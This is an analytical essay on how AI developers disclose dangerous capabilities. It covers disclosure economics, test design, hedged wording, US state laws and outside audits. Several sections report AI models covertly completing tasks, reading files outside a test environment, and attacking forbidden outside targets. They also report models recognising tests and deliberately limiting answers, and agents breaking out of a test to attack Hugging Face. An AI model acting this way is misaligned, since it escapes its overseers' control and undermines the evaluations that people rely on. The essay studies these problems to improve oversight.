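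Suppose a model's hacking ability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and every developer knows its own model's figure and can prove it for free. Half of developers want their models to look capable to attract customers, and the other half want them to look harmless to avoid regulation. Outsiders can't tell which kind a developer is.

In equilibrium, developers who want to look capable disclose figures above 1/2, and developers who want to look harmless disclose figures below 1/2. The other half stay silent, and their figures are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Readers therefore learn nothing from silence, even though every developer has the facts, proof is free and every reader is perfectly rational. Suspicion doesn't help because silence has no worst-case type, in the terms of Hagenbach and her co-authors. If readers took silence to mean 1, developers who want to look capable would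 stay silent, and if they took it to mean 0, those who want to look harmless would.

A published warning about a dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence of candour than an admission of bad behaviour, because the warning may also be good advertising. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and among the best it has tested at completing covert tasks without detection. Neither finding would be likely to attract many customers. Anthropic also reports that the model exploited a weakness in a test environment to read files outside it, but an outside partner had seen this happen, so Anthropic may have expected it to become public anyway.

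### Do readers punish silence?

Some readers look closely at what a risk report leaves out. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic mentioned a "Model 2" that it has no plans to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that the model might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. These explanations have very different implications, so even a suspicious reader can't easily tell what the worst case is. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, also sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking which models and tests the company had covered when it reviewed 141,006 test runs for security incidents, and whether the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

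But scepticism puts pressure on a developer only if it affects decisions the developer cares about. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reports that the trust has not done so. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues that ordinary users tend to confuse cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, which gives firms a reason to invest in looking trustworthy. If so, the closest model is the one with credulous buyers, in which vague claims sell better than exact ones. The paper is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how customers read system cards.

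*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) raises a related concern, *safetywashing*, in which a firm looks safe because it publishes a lot of information that does little to improve safety. Readers who penalize developers only for disclosing nothing would encourage this, since a developer could satisfy them just by publishing a lot.

### What developers don't know about their own models

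Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The AI agents it had used to search its records had missed a set of transcripts containing the incident, and the company found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A reader who had assumed that Anthropic was hiding a fourth incident would have been right that there was one but, by Anthropic's account, wrong about why the company hadn't disclosed it.

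A model's scores can also depend on the details of the test and on who assigns them. After Anthropic updated a multiple-choice virology test, Claude Mythos 5 scored above Claude Opus 5 instead of below it, although Anthropic did not consider the changes in score meaningful. One expert gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how much it would help someone plan a chemical attack, while two others judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

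The wording of the instructions can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit restriction, it did so in 2 of 500. The model's rate of misbehaviour depends on what its users tell it, so neither figure is its true rate.

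The sender in Dye's model either knows x exactly or knows nothing. AI developers are more like the senders in Benabou and Laroque's model, whose information is noisy and whose false statements may be honest mistakes. They also resemble the boiler engineer, who has nothing to hide but would still give a wider range if the penalty for being wrong went up.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found signs of such recognition in Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of the coding tasks it re-ran in simulation, compared with 0.76% of the original work, which several models had done. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test Astra and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence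 either way.

Detecting a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute could not tell whether Astra attacked outside targets because it had detected that they were simulated. If so, it might not attack real ones.

A clean test result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the tests, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model never attacks forbidden targets and that it does so in 1% of runs. If 500 test runs produce no attacks, the odds that the model is harmless rise to about 150 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well throughout. The same 500 runs then give odds of only 4.9 to 1, and no number of further runs can raise them above 5 to 1. Records of the model's behaviour in real use would be better evidence, but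 the developer holds most of them.

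## Claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

A *negative capability claim* is a statement that a model lacks a given dangerous ability, or that its developer hasn't found it to have one. Developers often base these claims on tests that found no such ability, and use them to justify releasing a model with lighter safeguards. The claims are hard to support because a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't try hard enough, whereas a single success proves that it has the ability.

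### Why failed attempts prove little

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a computer system 100 times, and it fails every time. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt would fail all 100 about 37% of the time. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts with that model would expect about 100 successes.

More attempts reduce the role of luck but don't make up for a poor method. A model may fail because the testers worded the task badly or didn't give it the software an attacker would use, or because it refused. Researchers call the work of getting a model to do its best *elicitation*. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as not. If the testers had a 90% chance of eliciting the ability from a model that has it, their failure makes the odds 10 to 1 that the ability is absent. If they had only a 20% chance, the odds are 1.25 to 1.

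Evaluators can easily mistake a model's refusals for inability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, seemed to do worse than related models on a set of biology questions because it declined to answer 30% of them or gave deliberately limited answers. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

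A claim that was true at release can also become false because people write better tools for the model and learn how to use it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

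Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

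The trial was too small for such a difficult procedure. Its designers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the designers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have found no significant difference about 64% of the time if AI had doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, so the lack of a significant difference favours "no effect" by only about 1.5 to 1. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence, since the group with AI did slightly worse.

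Elicitation was a problem too. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for analysis. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

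| Sentence | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| "Novices with AI did not complete the core tasks significantly more often." | Yes, this is the main result. |
| "These models don't help novices in the laboratory." | No. The best estimate is a modest benefit. |
| "These models help novices in the laboratory." | Weakly. The pooled analysis puts the probability of some benefit on a typical task at 85.5%. |
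| "On a typical task, AI multiplies the chance of success by no more than about 2.6." | Fairly well, if the statistical model is sound. |
| "A novice couldn't make a dangerous virus with today's AI." | No. The trial used older models, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. |

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer AI tools for biology that make fewer errors. They also suggest that written tests may exaggerate how much AI helps novices. OpenAI reports in its card that every model it compared beat the median expert on a set of virology questions. A developer might overstate the danger by relying on such tests alone, or understate it by relying on the trial alone.

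### Four wordings

A developer whose tests found nothing alarming can report this in several ways. The four sentences in the table sound alike, but different facts would make each of them false.

| Wording | What would make it false | Who could prove that | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model lacks the ability." | anyone gets the model to show it, with any tools | anyone with enough access to the model | a great deal, if the developer has good grounds |
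| "It did not show the ability in our tests." | it did show it in those tests | staff, invited evaluators, or a court that obtains the records | as much as the tests were worth |
| "We have not determined that it has the ability." | the developer had already reached that conclusion | staff, or a court that obtains internal documents | almost nothing, since it is also true if nobody tested |
| "We cannot rule it out." | the developer had evidence that did rule it out | hardly anyone, and few people would have a reason to try | little, unless the developer says it only about some models |

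The first sentence describes the model, and the other three describe what the developer did or knows. An outsider can disprove the first without seeing any internal documents, so a developer that fears being wrong has a reason to choose one of the others.

The third wording, "we have not determined," gives the developer the most control. Developers often have a formal procedure for deciding that a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, the company's leaders and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence. If the testers have found something alarming but the committee hasn't met, the statement is still literally true.

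Readers may take a statement that a model didn't do something in tests to mean that it never does it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra "made no such attempts in these tests". But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Astra sometimes did attack outside targets. The results don't conflict, because the tests were different, but a reader who had shortened OpenAI's sentence to "Astra doesn't attack outside systems" would have been wrong. These tests measured what a model tends to do, not what it can do, but the same caution applies to claims about ability.

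Whether a developer can flatly deny that a model has a dangerous capability also depends on how it defines that capability. Under Anthropic's current definition, a model reaches CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, only if it could substitute for scarce experts. A model found to be below the threshold might therefore still give attackers significant help. To disprove the finding, a critic would have to show that the model can replace an expert, which is much harder than showing that it was useful.

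### From "does not reach" to "cannot rule out"

The wording of OpenAI's statements about hacking changed as its models improved. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

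OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* said that the model was very capable in cybersecurity but "does not reach High capability". The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* made the same unqualified claim about the next model. In the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High capability but couldn't rule this out, and would treat the model as High to be safe.

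The change followed from OpenAI's rule for interpreting three sets of hacking tests. Passing all three was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so OpenAI could rule out that rating for a model that failed any of them but not for one that passed them all. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. OpenAI had found its predecessor too inconsistent, yet the two models scored 90% and 87% on the test used to measure consistency and did equally well on another of the three. A developer can therefore flatly deny that one model has a dangerous capability and say it "cannot rule out" the capability in the next, even when the two models are nearly the same.

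OpenAI also lists reasons why its tests might overstate what the models can do. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. These limitations explain why passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is High, but they don't justify treating failure as proof that it isn't, since a model might fail because of poor elicitation.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Experts then watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. The model also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

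Doubt could end within 25 days because a working attack proves that a model has the ability. No comparable experiment could have shown in that time that Astra was *not* Critical. Even with working attacks, some judgement was needed, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the two detailed examples involve one browser and one operating system.

### What the law says about false statements

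California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that involves one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own safety policies.

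The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely says "the model lacks this ability" after a few careless tests could still break the law, because its confidence was unreasonable. The narrower claim that the model "did not show the ability in our tests" needs only an accurate record of the tests, though it might still be misleading if the developer knew that the tests were too weak to find anything.

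Without the exception, the law would penalise honest mistakes, so a careful developer would have reason to be vague, like the boiler engineer who widened her range when the penalty rose. The exception removes much of that pressure, but perhaps not all of it, because developers cannot be sure what a court will consider reasonable.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million while revising the bill. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer of a sufficiently large model, but the clause that sets the penalty mentions only those with revenue above $500 million. For them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. If a false statement has a 1% chance of being discovered,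 a single $1 million penalty deters only lies that gain the developer less than $10,000.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives it the same ban and exception, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the act gives private individuals no right to sue.

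Both laws require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, so it can't avoid the issue by saying nothing. They don't prescribe which of the four wordings it should use. One commenter in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that a penalty for false statements does more good than harm if developers have to give enough detail. Another pointed out that developers already have reasons to avoid the subject. Whether such a penalty helps on balance depends on how much detail a "summary" must contain, which the laws leave open.

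Proof is a further obstacle. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law provides no systematic way to check developers' compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistle-blowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, which describes the law as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Whistle-blowers matter most for the second and third wordings, since only insiders know what happened in the tests. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents, but legislators removed contractors from that protection, according to the Assembly's analysis.

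Both laws leave other legal duties in place. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* explains that New York's consumer law lets private individuals sue over deceptive practices. A customer might therefore be able to sue over a statement even though the RAISE Act gives her no claim. She would probably have to show that the statement was aimed at consumers, which could be difficult if it appeared deep in a technical report.

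Investors would have to rely on securities law. A false claim that a model lacks an ability could fall under Rule 10b-5 if the claim mattered to them. Softer wordings aren't automatically safe, because by the reasoning of the Omnicare ruling, an opinion can mislead through what it leaves out. "We have not determined that the model has this ability" could mislead investors in this way if the company's own testers believed that it did. The legal protection for forward-looking statements wouldn't help, because a claim about what a model can do today isn't a forecast.

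### Complaints so far

In response to the first public accusation under SB 53, OpenAI claimed that its model lacked a dangerous capability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required for a model with High hacking ability. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in its tests, and that its experts agreed.

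OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and had relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that the company couldn't prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker model had topped international rankings for working independently. OpenAI also called the policy itself ambiguous, though some critics thought it was clear.

OpenAI's sentence is hard to attack as false because it describes only what happened in its tests. But SB 53 separately penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own policy. If the policy requires the safeguards whenever a model is High, careful wording about the tests is no defence against that penalty. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under the ban on false statements seems to have become public.

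Florida went further under a different law, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state claimed that they had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, said the company had ignored internal and external safety warnings. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with the harm that followed. These are allegations, and they concern an ordinary consumer product more than catastrophic risk.

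The Florida Attorney General brought the case under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint relies on personal knowledge for OpenAI's public statements and on "information and belief" for everything else. Any lawsuit over a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability would begin with the same imbalance, because the claim is public but the evidence against it may be in the developer's files.

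In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's computers, an incident that many people would have expected California's SB 53 to cover. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require injury, death or a catastrophe. A developer could therefore be penalized for a false statement about a potential disaster, even if the disaster never happens, but face no penalty for failing to report an actual break-in that hurt nobody.

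### Legal caution or honest doubt?

A developer might say "we cannot rule it out" because that is true, or because its lawyers like a sentence that is almost impossible to disprove. The novice trial is one example of evidence that supports a hedge better than a flat statement that the model has or lacks the capability.

A developer can also have good reason to add safeguards when it is unsure whether its model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that safeguards cost the developer 1, and that releasing a model with the ability but no safeguards would do harm of 20. A developer that gives the harm the same weight as its own costs should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%. It might want to be 90% sure before announcing that the model does have it. If its estimate is between those figures, "we cannot rule it out, so we are adding safeguards" is both accurate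 and sensible. A reader who knows that the developer follows this rule learns that its estimate is between 5% and 90%. This is imprecise, but a developer that was sure its model was harmless would have to pay for unnecessary safeguards to send the same message.

OpenAI's hedges changed how it handled its models. When it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it switched on the safeguards for that level. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. Outsiders can't fully check what these steps cost, and a warning that a model may be extraordinarily good at hacking can attract customers as well as worry them. Still, "cannot rule out" was more informative here than it would be in a standard disclaimer.

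Fear of lawsuits alone also doesn't explain OpenAI's wording well. The GPT-5.3-Codex card, published a month after SB 53 took effect, says without hedging that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". If lawyers had been removing every claim that might prove false, they would have removed that one too. OpenAI did hedge about hacking, where the model had passed every test, and it later replaced its hedge about Astra with a definite finding. Four models from one company are too few to rule out legal caution, which may have influenced individual sentences.

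The same card suggests that checking what a developer does when its tests are inconclusive is more useful than checking its wording. OpenAI added safeguards even though it couldn't be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had High hacking ability. It also had no definitive way to tell whether the model could work alone for long periods, but it treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason to leave safeguards out.

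## Rules that could make disclosures more informative

In July 2026 Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much from the California and New York laws but adds yearly outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The act also contains some version of most of the remedies that the disclosure models suggest. Each remedy addresses a different failure, and most have side effects.

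### Listing every test

Requiring developers to report every test they run, including the failures, would counter selective reporting. If readers knew that a developer had run only five tests and passed all five, they would not need to discount those results for unreported failures.

The main danger of requiring developers to list their tests is that they would test less. In the earlier models of testing, a seller has no reason to pay for a test if buyers can see that the seller took it, and DeMarzo and colleagues make the same point. A list therefore works best alongside a set of compulsory tests. Developers could still skip other tests, and would have more reason to if they had to list every test they ran.

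When a large developer releases a new model, Illinois requires it to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, give the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require a full list of tests. Since the developer writes the framework, it has considerable control over which assessments count. An alarming result from a test that staff ran outside the framework might not appear in the summary, although leaving it out could still make the summary misleading.

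### Standard tests and fixed formats

If every developer had to run the same test and report the score in the same way, none could hide a poor result behind a phrase like "low risk". The disclosure models support this rule, but they suggest the pass mark matters more than the reporting format.

DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who choose their own pass/fail tests choose ones that are too easy. Suppose a test of x produces a result three times in four. The certificate shows the pass mark, but buyers can't see which test a silent seller took.

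| Pass mark | Sellers with a certificate | Price with a certificate | Price without one | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, which sellers choose | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 0.58, which informs buyers best | 32% | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.045 |

With the easy test, a product worth 0.4 gets a certificate and sells for 0.67, although 0.33 would be closer to its value. The best pass mark is halfway between the two prices, so that each product sells at the price closer to its value.

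Sellers wouldn't choose the harder test themselves. If buyers expected it, a seller could secretly use a test with a pass mark of 0.37. More of its products would pass and sell for 0.68. Those that failed would still sell for 0.37, because buyers would assume the seller had used the harder test. The seller's average income would rise from 0.50 to 0.52. A legal minimum of 0.58 removes this incentive.

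When tests cost money, a slightly higher minimum also reduces spending on them. It raises the price that sellers get if they disclose nothing, so fewer of them test. This effect is tiny near the mark that sellers choose for themselves, while buyers gain noticeably from the better sorting. Buyers would learn even more from exact figures, which would reduce the error to 0.037, but sellers have no reason to pay for that much detail.

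Illinois standardises the format of summaries, which must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare developers, although each large developer still defines its own danger thresholds. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so readers are more likely to notice if a threshold has moved. California may go further. Its recommendations for new legislation, published on 18 November 2026, include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026).

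A common test is useful only to the extent that its results track the danger. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI evaluations aim for results that others can reproduce and compare, often under simplified conditions. Real attackers adapt, and they work in settings that the tests leave out. If lawmakers fixed today's tests in a statute, developers might publish precise, comparable scores that measure catastrophic risk poorly, and they could train their models for tests they knew in advance. It seems safer for the law to name a body that can revise the tests.

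### Protecting honest estimates

A *safe harbour* shields certain statements from liability if the sender meets stated conditions. It addresses the problem of the boiler engineer, who was honest but preferred the slogan "built to last" to giving a range, because a wrong range carried a penalty of 10.

Suppose a new law protects reasonable estimates made in good faith, and courts wrongly refuse the protection one time in ten. Her expected penalty for an honest mistake falls from 10 to 1, and she goes back to publishing a range of about two years on either side of her estimate.

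In a 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, in the form of safe harbours for good-faith reporting. The paper draws on a discussion among 22 experts, some of whom worried about what happens when a developer, an evaluator or a government body describes a way an AI system could cause harm before a defence exists. Those who disclose such a risk may face legal or reputational consequences. Jackson and colleagues argue that, without protection, they may have strong reasons to suppress information that others need. The paper does not measure how much information developers now withhold.

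Marinovic and Varas's model gives this argument some support, because its managers disclose bad news only to avoid the penalty for hiding it.

The same models also give a reason to oppose safe harbours. Courts can't always tell honest mistakes from dishonest claims, so a safe harbour protects some dishonest senders too. In the earlier example, where a seller pays damages if its product proves to be worth less than the price, the effect of a safe harbour depends on how heavy liability already was. If the seller loses 4 for each unit of overpayment, a safe harbour that halves its expected losses makes exact figures credible. If it loses 2, exact figures are already credible, and halving the losses makes all its statements uninformative.

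A safe harbour could also encourage boilerplate if protection depends on including a warning, as it does for company forecasts under US securities law. A better condition would be something that only a developer that had assessed the risk could supply, such as a numerical estimate and the records behind it. Even then, the vaguest statements would remain the hardest to prove false, so a safe harbour can reduce the legal risk of making a precise claim but can't make it as low as the risk of making a vague one.

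A narrow rule could stop courts from using a risk report against whoever made it, while preserving liability for any harm the model causes. If publishing a warning also excused the developer from that liability, the developer could describe a danger, release the model anyway and leave bystanders with the losses.

Illinois, like California and New York, exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Illinois exemption covers only the act's own ban on false statements, so it would not by itself stop investors or customers from suing under other laws. The act's penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, they are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can seek them. A developer whose lawyers make it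 write vaguely is probably more worried about lawsuits under other laws.

### Telling only the regulator

Some facts are harmful to publish because competitors or attackers could use them. A confidential report avoids most of that harm and still informs someone who can act on the facts.

Illinois will require large developers to give its emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and only officials who need to know may see them. California's SB 53 has similar rules for summaries sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

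Confidential reports to a regulator can reduce public disclosure by making buyers think better of sellers who stay silent. In the running example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stayed silent and sold for 0.1. Now suppose every seller reports x privately to a regulator, which bans products below 0.1. Buyers know that any product still sold without disclosure is above 0.1, so they pay more for it. The price of these products rises to 0.2 and the disclosure threshold rises to 0.3, so sellers between 0.2 and 0.3 stop publishing.

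This doesn't hurt buyers, because the range of hidden values is still only 0.2 wide and the worst products are off the market. But the benefit comes entirely from the ban. If the regulator filed the reports without banning anything, the public would know no more than before, and developers could truthfully say they had informed the authorities.

A duty to hand over "any assessment" also has the weakness of every duty to disclose what one knows, because a developer with fewer assessments has less to hand over. The Illinois act limits this weakness a little by requiring developers to describe how they assess the risks of internal use.

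Jackson and colleagues prefer tiered disclosure to all-or-nothing disclosure. The public would get the general conclusions, and trusted technical bodies would get the detailed scenarios and numbers. Some workshop participants thought outsiders would often learn more from the structure of a risk model than from its exact figures, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They also mentioned the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a third party because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

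The Illinois act also requires a developer that redacts part of a published report to say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. If the developer describes its redactions honestly, readers could tell whether it removed a trade secret or instructions for an attack. The developer's auditors will be able to check the descriptions because the act lets them see the unredacted text.

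### Outside audits

Unlike the other remedies, an audit addresses the problem that outsiders can't tell whether a developer's claims are true. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

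The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks and reports. The auditor can do this without judging how dangerous a model is, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. However, the same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor might have to check whether the developer's risk claims were true. How much an audit reveals about risk depends largely on whether auditors read their task that way.

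The developer also chooses its auditor. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, competing certifiers offer the same easy tests that sellers would choose for themselves. A monopoly certifier sets a harder test but charges so much that fewer sellers take it. Competing auditors may therefore need a minimum standard as much as developers do, but the Illinois act refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Jackson and colleagues suggest that someone other than the developer could assign auditors at random, and that no organisation should both advise and audit the same developer.

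A public registry of auditors, as in California's AB 1405, would make it easier to find out who the auditors are and whether they have a record of leniency. It wouldn't by itself raise the standard for passing an audit. Singer and colleagues think California also needs to strengthen the wider system of evaluators that its "trust but verify" approach relies on.

A developer that believes its model is safe has a reason to ask for a harder check than the law requires. In an extension of the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, sellers with good private information choose tests that are harder to pass, which sets them apart from other sellers. Voluntary arrangements could work this way, including the White House accord and developers' pledges to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see tests as they happen, whereas a yearly auditor must reconstruct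 them from records. But a developer that can end the arrangement at will may do so just before bad news arrives, so the pledge is weaker evidence than several years of uninterrupted access.

### When an outside check silences the best

Outside checks can also reduce what developers volunteer. Quigley and Walther (2017) call this *reverse unraveling* in *Inside and outside information*. Their main example is a bank that can pay to prove the quality of its assets before investors see the result of a government stress test.

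In the running example, suppose a buyer takes a product only if she expects x to be at least 0.6. A sale is worth 1 to the seller, and proof costs 0.2. With no outside check, sellers with x above 0.6 prove it and make a sale, and buyers refuse all the others.

Now an inspector publishes an estimate of x, but only after the seller has decided whether to disclose. The estimate can be wrong by up to a known margin in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the margin is 0.26 and buyers expect every seller above 0.6 to disclose, a silent seller needs an estimate above 0.86 to convince buyers that it is one of the good ones. Even a perfect product would get a lower estimate 23% of the time. Proof costs only a fifth of a sale, so every seller above 0.6 pays for it, even the seller of a perfect product.

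If the inspector improves slightly and the margin falls to 0.24, the mark falls to 0.84 and a perfect product misses it only 17% of the time. Its seller now prefers to save the 0.2 and wait for the inspector. Buyers realise that some silent products are excellent, so they accept lower estimates. That leads sellers of slightly worse products to stay silent too, which raises buyers' opinion of silent products further. The process stops when only sellers between 0.6 and 0.78 disclose, and a silent seller needs an estimate of 0.63.

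| | Margin of 0.26, full disclosure | Margin of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who disclose | 40% | 18% |
| Sellers below 0.6 who make a sale | none | 7% |
| Buyer's average gain per seller she meets | 0.080 | 0.075 |

A slightly better inspector has left buyers slightly worse off. Sellers gain because fewer of them pay for proof and some poor products pass inspection.

At a margin of 0.26, full disclosure is one equilibrium, but there is another in which the best sellers stay silent. Quigley and Walther give reasons to expect the second, including that every seller does at least as well in it. In this example, such an equilibrium first appears when the margin falls to about 0.35. If sellers and buyers switched to it immediately, the share of sellers who disclose would drop from 40% to 28% at that point. The drop is sudden whether or not they switch immediately.

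Away from these sudden drops, better outside information can increase or reduce disclosure. Quigley and Walther find that it tends to reduce disclosure when receivers start out pessimistic, and can increase it when they start out optimistic. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, also find that public information can encourage managers to disclose more. A study by Shahhosseini, cited by Quigley and Walther, provides some evidence of crowding out in banking. US banks that underwent stress tests wrote off fewer loans and reclassified loan losses more often, which Quigley and Walther take as a sign that the banks' accounts became less transparent.

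The published version, *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), treats some of this silence as useful for banks. If strong banks say nothing, investors can't pick out the weak ones and start a run on them. The paper therefore concludes that a regulator should aim for "public speech and private silence". That advice doesn't carry over easily to AI. Hiding a bank's weakness may prevent harm because a run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, but a dangerous model remains dangerous even if people believe it is safe.

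Quigley and Walther also say that where full transparency is best, as in the used-car market, there is a case for publishing very little outside information, so that sellers have to disclose what they know. This assumes that sellers can prove what they say, which AI developers often can't. If a developer could never have proved something alone, an audit of it doesn't replace any proof the developer would have given. Audits are more likely to replace such proof when developers could make their results checkable themselves, for example by releasing their test data.

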